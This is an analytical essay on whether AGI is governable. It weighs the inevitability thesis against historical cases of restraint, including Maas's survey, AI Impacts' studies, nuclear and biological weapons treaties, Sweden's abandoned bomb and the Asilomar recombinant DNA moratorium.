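# Historical cases of technological restraint as evidence on whether AGI is governable

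## What can past restraint show about the claim that AGI is inevitable?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence, the target of most proposed bans, is AI that far exceeds people across that range. Many people who work on these systems believe that AGI will arrive whatever governments, companies or the public decide. If this claim, known as the inevitability thesis, is true, nobody has much reason to try to stop AGI. The usual reply is that people have held back technologies before, including nuclear and biological weapons, some kinds of genetic engineering and nuclear-powered aircraft, so perhaps they can do it again.

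In this debate, technological restraint is an actor's decision not to develop, or at least not to deploy, a technology it had reason to want. A moratorium is an agreed halt to an activity, usually until stated conditions are met. Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it.

### The arguments for inevitability

Prospect (2025) reported that almost everyone in the AI industry sees an AGI future as inevitable. The popular version of this thesis is a slogan. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in 2019 that "Technology happens because it is possible." Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, quotes this remark at the start of his Guardian essay against the thesis, *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025). Altman's remark contains no reason why possible things should get built, and the more careful versions of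 the thesis differ on the reason.

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed a "technological completion conjecture", which holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will sooner or later obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Bostrom reasons that neglect gets easier to undo as time passes. If funders ignore a capability today, someone may later reach it by an indirect route, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the direct route very easy. For AGI, this would mean that a ban has to hold even as AGI keeps getting easier to build.

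Bostrom allows that the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too hard to reach with any amount of work. Or people might never build the only technology that provides it, even though they could and other research continues. A permanent ban on AGI that left the rest of science running would be an exception of the second kind. The conjecture therefore predicts that restraint won't last, rather than ruling it out by definition.

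In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe gave a different reason, competition between states and between firms. Those that adopt a technology that makes them richer or stronger tend to beat those that don't, and the others copy it to survive, even if nobody wants the overall result. But rivalry pushes technology down a fixed path only where military and economic competition is strong, and elsewhere culture and politics have more room to shape it. If Dafoe is right, cases of restraint under fierce rivalry should count for much more as evidence than cases where little was at stake.

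In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft AI, and his co-author Bhaskar argue that nearly every foundational technology, from pickaxes to planes, gets cheaper and easier to use, and then spreads. Suleyman counts 24 earlier general-purpose technologies (ones with uses across the whole economy, such as electricity) that spread around the globe, according to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly. Containment, which Suleyman defines as the ability to monitor, curtail, control and if necessary close down a technology, has nearly always failed. Even nuclear weapons, among the most contained technologies in history, don't count as a solved case, because a bad actor might still get hold of one, as Wally Boston's review of the book reports. Suleyman and Bhaskar expect AI to spread for similar reasons, citing geopolitical rivalry, large profits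 and an open research culture. But their first chapter, "Containment Is Not Possible", ends by insisting that containment must be possible, and the book closes with ten steps towards it.

A technology is called "foundational" or "general-purpose" largely because it has spread. A list of such technologies can't include one that people stopped early, because nobody would know that it belonged there. The 24 cases therefore show only that technologies which spread widely were hard to contain. They also mostly concern what happens after invention, whereas the inevitability thesis is about whether the invention happens at all.

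### What a counterexample can refute

One clear case of restraint refutes the universal claim that people will build whatever they can. No number of abandoned bombs or aircraft can refute the claim that someone will build AGI, but these cases do remove a premise people often use to support it. Without the universal claim, they have to show that AGI in particular is too tempting or too easy to build for people to resist. That depends on the incentives for building AGI and the cost of doing so, and it is at least possible to find evidence about both.

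No historical record can refute the claim that AGI will be built eventually, because people may still build a technology they have left unbuilt for eighty years. Bostrom's version of the claim is also about capabilities rather than particular projects. Soviet officials cancelled OGAS, an early plan for a national computer network, but the internet was built anyway. OGAS is therefore a fair example of one state turning down a technology, but not of the world going without it.

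How much this matters depends on whether "governable" means that people can stop AGI for good, delay it, or steer it by influencing which systems come first, who controls them and how those people may use them. Only a permanent stop contradicts the completion conjecture. Bostrom accepts that funding decisions change when a capability arrives, and that its effects depend on the order of inventions and on the laws and culture around them. Anders Sandberg builds a strategy on this point in *Differential Technology Development*. He takes the conjecture seriously, doubts that bans can hold forever, and proposes speeding up technologies that reduce risk so that they arrive before the dangerous ones.

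However, steering may not be the easy option. Suleyman (2025), in *From the Page*, an excerpt from the book, stresses how quickly makers lose control of what they make. Thomas Edison meant the phonograph to record people's thoughts and help the blind, and was horrified when most buyers wanted music.

Lovely's Guardian essay is mainly an argument about delay. Lovely concedes that, if humans last for many millennia, nobody can know that they won't build AGI at some point. But Lovely argues that people who call AGI inevitable usually mean that it is coming soon and that resistance is futile. Whether it comes in five, 20 or 100 years makes a great difference, and Lovely thinks that people have far more control over this than the industry admits. One piece of evidence is that the computing power needed to train GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, existed more than a decade earlier,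 but nobody used it that way because nobody knew that it was worth doing. This example shows that timing depends on what people believe and fund, but the delay came from ignorance that no longer exists.

Lovely also cites the historian Philip Zelikow, who thinks it unclear when, or even whether, anyone would have built an atomic bomb if the United States had not done so during the Second World War. Zelikow's judgement can't be tested, but it counts against treating the bomb as the obvious example of an inevitable invention. In July 2026 Lovely published a post titled *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence*. A case for stopping needs evidence that restraint can last, which an argument about timing doesn't provide.

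### Maas's survey of paths not taken

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, argued in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that states, firms and inventors have delayed or abandoned a surprising number of strategically promising technologies, including some that people at the time thought were inevitable. The essay drew on a list of candidate cases, about 160 by Maas's count, with subjective ratings of how strong the restraint was and how well each case would transfer to AGI. Maas warned that many of the cases still needed much more analysis, so the figure is not a count of confirmed cases of restraint.

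The essay sorts the delays by cause. The table adds how each one ended.

| Cause of delay | Maas's example | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed an easy improvement | The flying shuttle, a device that speeds up weaving, came some five thousand years after weaving itself | An inventor introduced it in 1733 |
| Uncertainty about the law | Investors avoided mechanised sawmills in England for centuries, in the mistaken belief that Parliament had outlawed them | The mills came |
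| Local taste | American buyers in the early 1900s turned from electric cars to petrol ones | Electric cars returned about a century later |
| Government policy | Japan's Tokugawa shogunate restricted firearms for about 250 years | Japan rearmed in the nineteenth century |
| Political and bureaucratic infighting | India's nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union's first long-range missiles arrived late | Both states built them |
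| Earlier choices absorbed money and hardware | Neural networks lost out for decades to symbolic AI, which works with hand-written rules | Neural networks became the dominant form of AI |

Every one of these delays ended with the technology in use. They are good evidence that a useful technology can be delayed for decades or centuries, but they don't provide any evidence that people can stop one permanently. Several aren't restraint even by Maas's own definition, which requires a decision to withhold the technology. Weavers, for example, went without the flying shuttle because they hadn't thought of it.

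The abandoned projects come closer to supporting the argument. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a weapon that would have spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, planned a ten-gigaton device, some 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but it was never built. The United States dropped Project Westford, a scheme to secure its radio communications by putting half a billion copper needles into orbit. Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began also ended without a bomb. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, cancelled a ten-year AI programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more applied computing.

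The reasons people gave up these technologies are often hard to establish. In the Verfassungsblog essay, Maas acknowledges that some decision-makers thought the technology unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and that in other cases the driving force was political instability, institutional infighting or diplomatic haggling. Maas finds genuine concern about risks, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure only "in a few cases". Those few matter most to anyone who hopes to restrain AGI because it is dangerous. From the rest, Maas draws the more general lesson that factors other than scientific failure can stop a technology. Law and policy could work on budgets, institutional rivalries and officials' perceptions of a technology, as well as on treaties.

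The most original part of the essay explains why people overlook restraint. They remember dangerous new weapons and failed arms control agreements, while a weapon that nobody built gets little attention, if anyone documented it at all. People also misread the cases they do know. When a state turns down a powerful technology because of risk or cost, later observers tend to mistake its restraint for an engineering failure. They assume that the technology could never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it.

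Maas concluded that the record of past restraint should temper pessimism, but that AI lacks several of the features that helped in earlier cases, and that restraint should be kept as a backup alongside other strategies. In a 2022 note accompanying the essay, Maas added that it was "not yet my view" that restraint was warranted as a strategy.

### The missing denominator

The longlist can't show how often people resist a tempting technology, because Maas searched only for cases of restraint and there is no matching count of cases in which people gave in. The 160 cases on the list would mean that people resisted half of all comparable temptations if history held 320 of them, but only one in a hundred if it held 16,000. Nobody knows which total is closer to the truth, or what should count as a temptation.

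The argument about forgotten cases doesn't solve this problem, because people forget failed restraint too. Sandberg covers both successes and failures. The failures include numerous bills in the United States Congress to outlaw phonographs, gramophones and video recorders. Few people remember these bills, because the machines spread anyway. Other failures include American export controls on encryption in the 1990s, the prosecution of file sharing, and decades of global effort against recreational drugs. Sandberg concludes that none of the bans surveyed, including the better ones, was watertight. These cases aren't a random sample either, but they include failures that a list of successes leaves out.

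Some cases of apparent restraint may not have involved giving up anything worth having. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to culture, because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. A simpler explanation is that batteries at the time stored too little energy for long trips. If so, buyers chose the better car, and their choice wasn't restraint. The explanations overlap, because taste affects investment and investment affects batteries, but a case that engineering might explain on its own is weak evidence against a thesis about technologies that are useful enough. Weather weapons raise a similar doubt. Maas credits treaties with ending the programmes of the Vietnam era, while Sandberg points out that cloud seeding was limited and unreliable, and that militarily useful weather control still doesn't exist. Sandberg also thinks that bans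 on human reproductive cloning have held simply because very few people want it.

### A stricter test

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how advanced AI may develop, tried to screen out cases like these in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project counts a case only if an actor might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back out of concern about harms that would not fall directly on that actor. That excludes technologies abandoned because of cost overruns or low demand. The remaining cases are much closer to the situation of an AI company or government that expects to gain from AGI while others bear much of the risk.

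AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises three cases that the group's researcher Jeffrey Heninger investigated. The largest is geoengineering, which means deliberately cooling the planet, for instance by releasing particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that its benefits could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. The actors who stand to gain most have not pursued it, citing a lack of research into whether it is feasible and safe, but climate scientists and activist groups had effectively prevented that research. The norm against research was powerful but depended on few people. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

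Nuclear power spread, but many countries blocked or hindered it, sometimes losing tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year as a result. Italy banned it. In the United States, according to AI Impacts, safety oversight made plants ten times as expensive to build. Restraint can therefore make a technology look uncompetitive, which complicates the objection that abandoned technologies were simply worse. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction. Then regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, engineers learned less, and the cost no longer fell at that rate.

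The remaining case is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, which AI Impacts estimates would have been worth many thousands of lives and billions or trillions of dollars. The first covid challenge trial took place only after several vaccines had been approved by the usual route. Ethical concerns, enforced by review boards, caused the delay. AI Impacts sees a common mechanism in which regulators are blamed if they approve something that goes wrong, but hardly at all if they refuse something that would have gone well.

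These sums are large, but most of the value would not have gone to the people making the decision. An earlier vaccine would have helped society a great deal without necessarily earning Pfizer or Moderna much more, because demand wasn't changing that quickly. Much of the gain from nuclear power is cleaner air, which utilities can't charge for. AI Impacts can't say whether the real temptation was closer to $10 billion or to $1 trillion, and calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance. It expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, which would give companies a stronger incentive to pursue it. The project's sampling also has the same limitation as Maas's. Its researchers begin by searching for cases that look like resisted temptations, so neither its three cases nor Maas's 160 can show how often restraint occurs.

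The restraint in these cases was also partial. The challenge trials did eventually take place, though late. Geoengineering had not gone ahead when AI Impacts wrote, which the group found unsurprising while the damage from warming was still fairly low. France kept building nuclear reactors while Italy refused to have them. A country that refuses nuclear power still lowers its risk of accidents at home, whatever its neighbours do. But the claim that AGI is inevitable requires only that someone, somewhere, will build it, so one country giving up AGI alone does not refute the claim and may only change who builds it first.

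## Did treaties hold back nuclear and biological weapons?

If one country's restraint only changes who builds a technology first, the natural remedy is an agreement that binds every country able to build it. Governments first tried to negotiate such an agreement for nuclear weapons in 1946 and agreed on one for biological weapons in 1972.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. As Zaidi and Dafoe explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), the offer grew out of a report by experts led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The experts doubted that inspections alone could stop countries from cheating. They wanted a United Nations authority to own all the raw material for bombs and run every plant with a military use. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no country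 would gain a decisive advantage if the system collapsed.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the UN that June, made it much harder for the Soviet Union to accept. The permanent members of the Security Council would lose their veto over atomic matters, and violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack. Soviet resources would be surveyed before the United States gave up anything. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its uranium reserves and its scientific progress, both unknown to the Americans, and that Baruch wanted to learn about both before deciding whether to continue negotiating.

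Days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, keep the veto, and punish violations under their own laws. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of the Baruch Plan "overdetermined", meaning it had more causes than it needed, and think better policymaking would not have saved it. Any order of steps for carrying out the plan favoured one side. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. Many American officials wanted the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army in Europe, and expected to stay ahead for years. In 1948 General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the American bomb project, compared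 the two countries' industries to an automobile and an oxcart. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb the following year. Stalin had committed himself to building one in August 1945, and historians doubt he would have accepted any form of international control.

The United States built the bomb and used it on two cities before governments began to negotiate, so the nuclear case is not an example of people declining to invent a dangerous technology. Later restraint mostly concerned which other countries would get the bomb. The number of nuclear weapons rose from under 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

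### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its safeguards

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968, took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties. *Three Strikes*, a 2026 essay from NTI, an American group that works on nuclear risks, describes the treaty's bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise to pursue disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

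Countries can check the first promise because a bomb needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to make. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share, usually with gas centrifuges, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks the world's weapons. Most power reactors need less than 5%, while weapons typically use about 90%. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, and reprocessing plants separate it out. Enrichment and reprocessing plants are therefore the main chokepoint.

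NPT members without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each country keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and inspectors check these against their own measurements. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved the material. If a country takes material for a bomb, safeguards make it more likely that others will find out in time to react, but they can't physically prevent it. They work less well against plants that a country never declared. After inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret programme in 1991, the IAEA drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but countries can choose whether to sign it.

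NTI credits the NPT and the institutions around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. How much credit they deserve depends on how many such states there would have been without them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Knox and Squassoni (2021) point to a less famous Pentagon forecast from the same year, which put the eventual total at twelve. Ten countries have acquired nuclear weapons, which is 15 fewer than Kennedy's highest figure but only two fewer than the Pentagon's. Five years before the NPT existed, the Pentagon also expected cost, lack of military need and moral pressure to deter some countries.

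*The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (Poor Toulabi, 2021) suggests one reason for the gloomier forecasts of nuclear spread. American analysts borrowed the word "proliferation" from cell biology in the early 1960s, and it encouraged them to think of weapons as multiplying by themselves. This was an earlier case of treating a technology's spread as inevitable, and the forecasts overestimated how many countries would get the bomb.

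### How many countries held back

*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) gives the most careful count of nuclear programmes. It covers the 31 countries known to have at least explored a weapons programme, close to the lower end of Maas's range. Harvard's summary of the paper reports that 17 of them launched one. Eva Gudbergsdottir, writing for the Middlebury Institute, where Bleek teaches, gives 16 and cites the paper's introduction. Both report that ten countries acquired weapons they could deliver.

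*Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) measures ability instead of interest. It counts the countries that developed "nuclear latency", the capacity to build a bomb, between 1939 and 2012, based on whether they had an enrichment or reprocessing plant. The total is also 31, but the list is different. It includes the Netherlands, for example, which has enriched uranium for decades without showing serious interest in a bomb.

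| Starting group | Countries | Acquired nuclear weapons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explored a weapons programme (Bleek) | 31 | 10 | 32% |
| Launched a weapons programme (Bleek) | 16 or 17 | 10 | 59–63% |
| Developed the capacity to build a bomb (Fuhrmann and Tkach) | 31 | 10 | 32% |

Most countries whose leaders considered a nuclear bomb never acquired one, but most of those that launched a programme did. Of the 21 countries that explored the idea without acquiring weapons, 14 or 15 never launched a programme. Several AI companies are already spending heavily on building AGI, so they look more like countries that had launched a programme than countries still considering one.

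Some countries that launched a nuclear weapons programme ended up without a bomb against their will. According to the political scientist Jacques Hymans, at least half of the nuclear weapons projects launched since 1970 have definitively failed. He blames rulers in developing countries who undermined the professionalism of their own scientists, rather than the NPT, although the treaty took effect in 1970.

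The latency figures are better evidence against the idea that countries build whatever they can, since 21 countries had the means to make fissile material and never built an arsenal. But Fuhrmann and Tkach use a low threshold, counting even Yugoslavia, which could produce only laboratory quantities of plutonium. They also found that 22 of the 31 countries built plants at least partly for military purposes. And stopping short of a bomb can bring some of its benefits. In their preliminary analysis, countries with latent capacity were nearly 40% less likely to become the target of a military dispute. Some of these countries may have been preserving the option to build a bomb rather than giving it up.

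### Why countries stopped, and the case of Sweden

Some countries stopped because they had a powerful ally. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) examines which enemies each potential nuclear power faced and whether a nuclear-armed ally supported it. Others responded to pressure. Libya agreed in 2003 to dismantle its nuclear and chemical programmes in exchange for an end to sanctions and normal relations with the West. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them as apartheid was ending and joined the NPT in 1991.

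Controls on supply have a mixed record. During the Second World War, the historian Alex Wellerstein recounts, American officials tried to secure the rights to every significant known deposit of uranium ore. This did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. A subtler form of supply control worked better on Sweden, though several other causes also contributed to Sweden's restraint.

*Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter 2019) traces the Swedish programme to August 1945, when the armed forces asked the country's new defence research agency to study the atomic bomb. From 1949 Sweden planned its civilian reactors so that they could also make plutonium for weapons. They would run on natural uranium and heavy water, so that Sweden would not need to import enriched uranium under strict American export controls. By 1955 the agency had concluded that Sweden could build a bomb once it had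 the plutonium. Its scientists aimed for an arsenal of 100 tactical weapons.

Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, initially favoured building a bomb, but the issue split his Social Democratic Party. Inga Thorsson, who led the party's women's federation, declared that it would publicly oppose the bomb. In 1956 Erlander persuaded the party's board to postpone the decision. He argued that Sweden didn't yet know enough about the technology and that building a bomb would complicate disarmament talks between the Americans and the Soviets. Two years later parliament funded only research into protection against nuclear attack, although scientists used this as cover to keep studying weapons design.

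The delay gave opponents time to organise. In 1957, 40% of Swedes supported a Swedish bomb and 36% opposed it. By 1965, 17% supported it and 69% opposed it. The armed forces lost enthusiasm too. The army and navy expected most of the nuclear money to go to the air force, which worried that a bomb would take money from its new fighter.

Meanwhile, the United States made a Swedish bomb harder to build and less necessary. It let Sweden buy and manufacture American missiles, which gave Washington leverage. It also cut the price of enriched uranium for buyers who agreed not to use it for weapons. This made light-water reactors, which run on enriched uranium, cheaper to operate than the heavy-water reactors that the bomb depended on. Sandberg recommends a similar strategy of helping a safer technology get ahead of a more dangerous one. Swedish commanders also came to believe that the United States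 would defend them. American officials had written down such an intention in 1960, but Jonter found no evidence that they told the Swedish government.

Sweden signed the NPT in August 1968. By then it had most of what it needed for a bomb, though it still lacked a reprocessing plant, a supply of heavy water and a finished delivery system. The treaty confirmed a decision that Swedish leaders had largely made already, but the earlier disarmament talks had given Prime Minister Tage Erlander a reason to wait.

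### The nuclear agreements in 2026

Disarmament, the second half of the NPT bargain, is going badly. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 with no successor. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), the two largest arsenals have no agreed limits for the first time in over fifty years. China is rapidly expanding its arsenal.

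In May 2026 the members of the NPT ended their five-yearly review conference without agreement for the third time in a row. The main dispute was over a sentence barring Iran from ever seeking, developing or acquiring nuclear weapons. As Flatoff and Kimball report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, the United States insisted on it. Iran refused, and objected that the final draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The five recognised nuclear powers worked together, despite their quarrels, to remove specific disarmament commitments from the text. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, noted in the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) that the treaty remains in force, but urged members to take the three failures "very seriously".

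The attacks on Iran raise the question of who enforces the treaty. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and the United States accused it of enriching uranium to levels with no civilian purpose. Iran denied that it was close to a bomb. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in June 2025 and again in February 2026, and bombed facilities that were under IAEA safeguards. Israel, which has nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty, had already bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Such attacks can delay a programme, and the threat of them may deter other countries. But they also give those countries reason to doubt that accepting inspections will keep them safe.

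Commercial pressures may also lead more countries to enrich uranium. Russia has more than 40% of the world's enrichment capacity, and the United States will ban imports of Russian enriched uranium from 2028. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that countries are considering building enrichment plants in case supplies run short. Building one would bring a country closer to being able to make a bomb.

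### A biological weapons treaty without inspectors

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States without waiting for other countries to do the same. Most Western programmes were already over. Poor Toulabi dates the end of Britain's pursuit of these weapons to 1956, France's to 1967 and Canada's to 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, so in the West, as in Sweden, the treaty came after the decision to stop.

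The Convention bans countries from developing, producing or keeping biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. A laboratory may therefore grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The Convention provides for no inspectors, and even an inspector could find it hard to tell which the laboratory was doing. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. Negotiators spent years on a verification system, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001.

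The Soviet Union joined the Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Cross and Carus write in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (October 2025) that the programme employed tens of thousands of people, lasted more than six decades and probably produced effective munitions. American intelligence grossly underestimated it, which a former head of the US National Intelligence Council called the country's worst intelligence failure of the Cold War. Biological weapons programmes are harder to detect than nuclear ones because the research looks almost the same as ordinary medical research, while nuclear programmes need specialised plants and often involve tests.

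Other countries besides the Soviet Union ignored the Convention. Cross and Carus find that the number of active biological weapons programmes peaked at ten in the late 1970s, just after the treaty took effect.

### Was it the norm, or were the weapons just not very useful?

Even so, few countries have ever had biological weapons. Poor Toulabi traced earlier allegations to their sources and found that many rested on vague or unverifiable claims, often from American officials. The resulting dataset lists ten countries that pursued biological weapons between 1946 and 2010 and six that possessed them. An earlier dataset by the political scientists Horowitz and Narang lists 16 and 11, partly because it includes German and Japanese programmes that ended in 1945. Most of the countries later gave up, and the last to acquire the weapons was Iraq in 1990.

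Because fewer countries were tempted by biological weapons, there is less restraint to explain. One explanation is a norm against using disease as a weapon, which is widely seen as abhorrent. Cross and Carus think the weapons' poor military value matters more. Most programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon. Only Japan used biological weapons on a large scale, in China before and during the Second World War, including plague attacks on Chinese cities. Cross and Carus also argue that the norm has been increasingly challenged in recent years without a matching rise in programmes. They think countries readily sign treaties giving up weapons they consider nearly useless.

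The lack of use is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 either, and few people conclude that nuclear weapons are useless. Cross and Carus also accept that governments hide their biological programmes for fear of political damage, so the norm does have some effect. But the order of events supports their explanation. The United States and Britain already had nuclear weapons when they gave up biological ones, which they hardly needed. The norm probably gave them a further reason to abandon a weapon that already offered little benefit. If so, the case doesn't show that a norm could hold back a technology that governments badly want, and the Soviet programme suggests that a norm without verification could not.

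Chemical weapons are a useful comparison because armies have used them far more often and their treaty provides for inspections. Poor Toulabi counts 18 countries that possessed them after 1946, and records four of these, the United States, China, India and South Korea, as ending possession in 1997, the year the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. The dates partly reflect a coding rule, which treats possession as over once a country declares its stockpile and puts it under international supervision. Still, the treaty brought those stockpiles under supervision, which the biological convention has no means of doing. The chemical treaty didn't stop Syrian government forces from using chemical weapons throughout the civil war.

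In April 2025 the US government reported that Russia and North Korea had offensive biological weapons programmes, that Iran still intended to research biological agents for offensive purposes, and that some Chinese activities raised concerns. Cross and Carus note that even four programmes would be a low number by historical standards, and they see little reason to expect new biotechnology to start an arms race. However, if countries have held back mainly because the weapons are poor, they could become less restrained if the weapons improve. Members of the Convention took up verification again in a working group they set up in December 2022, more than two decades after the earlier talks collapsed.

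## Why were recombinant DNA, heritable gene editing and nuclear-powered aircraft held back?

Some technologies have been held back without a binding global treaty. In 1974 biologists agreed among themselves to stop some experiments with recombinant DNA. Most countries with rules on heritable gene editing forbid it under their own laws. The United States gave up nuclear-powered aircraft in 1961 because its president saw no military use for them.

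### Recombinant DNA: a pause of seven months

To make recombinant DNA, scientists cut pieces of DNA from different organisms and join them. They then put the new molecule into a cell, often a bacterium, which copies the DNA as it multiplies.

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was the first scientist to hold back. In the early 1970s his laboratory joined DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, to DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents. Berg later said he wanted the virus to carry new genes into mammalian cells. Colleagues feared that bacteria carrying the virus's DNA might escape and give people cancer, so he put off the experiments until he could be sure there was no risk.

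In 1973 the biochemist Herbert Boyer described methods that made it far easier to combine DNA from any two organisms. Scientists who heard him asked the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the dangers, and Berg chaired the resulting committee. In July 1974 the committee published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments until an international conference could assess the risks. The moratorium delayed three types of experiment, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from AI. The committee kept the list short partly so that other scientists would accept it. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) recall "widespread consternation" among their colleagues, but write that everyone observed the moratorium even though nobody could enforce it.

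The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. They decided the research should resume under strict safety rules, with a small class of experiments still off limits. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 letter but voted against the conference's recommendations.

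In July 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, turned the recommendations into guidelines. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, each type of experiment had to meet one of four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Riskier experiments also needed bacteria weakened so that no more than about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. Scientists who ignored the guidelines could lose their NIH funding. Companies faced no such penalty but followed the rules anyway, and Congress never passed a law on the subject.

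The NIH loosened the guidelines as evidence of safety built up. Berg and Singer report that by 1995, scientists had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. Most of this work was no longer regulated, and some of it had become a high school exercise.

Biologists put off a few kinds of recombinant DNA experiments for a matter of months, but they never gave up the technology, and most never intended to. The pause is good evidence that researchers in a fast-moving field can all stop when respected colleagues ask them to, but much weaker evidence that they would give up something valuable for good.

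Grace finds it unclear whether the scientists would have halted a large part of the field if it had looked seriously dangerous. Some participants believed that nobody should ever constrain science. Several organisers noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were not. Robert Pollack, who first raised the alarm about Berg's work, admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if his own research had been at stake.

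The scientists were also cautious out of self-interest. On the last night of the conference, a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained the damages they might owe if their research hurt someone, which frightened many of them into agreeing on rules the next day. Many also hoped that regulating themselves would keep the government from regulating them.

The recombinant DNA case can't show whether the rules would have contained a real danger, because the feared dangers turned out to be close to non-existent. The weakened bacteria used for containment, for example, were hardier than the scientists believed.

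### What the biologists left off the agenda

Critics have long complained that the Asilomar conference ignored the ethics of genetic engineering. Berg and Singer reply that the organisers left ethics out on purpose, because time was short and the applications were still speculative. Berg and his fellow organiser David Baltimore told Grace that sticking to scientific questions was a large part of the conference's success. Participants agreed more easily because they avoided the subjects they were most likely to disagree about.

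One of these subjects was biological weapons, which many people thought the new convention had dealt with. But Cobb (2025), a historian of genetics, writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that members of the Soviet delegation were involved in their country's secret weapons programme. Another subject was money. A few weeks before the conference, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if this had come out in time, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich quickly.

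The public had little say at the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. In the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), policy scholar Shobita Parthasarathy argues that the conference reinforced the idea that only scientific experts should guide the rules, and that physical risks should be their main concern. *Taking responsibility*, an essay on the conference's legacy, argues that self-regulation protected scientists' autonomy in the short run but eventually led to distrust.

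Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had more of a say. Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* recounts that protesters at a packed hearing in 1976 held up a sign reading "No recombination without representation!" The city temporarily banned the research, then set up a review board of mostly non-scientists, which spent months drafting guidelines. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that such local rules helped the biotechnology industry grow around Boston. Neither public involvement nor the scientists' own rules stopped the technology.

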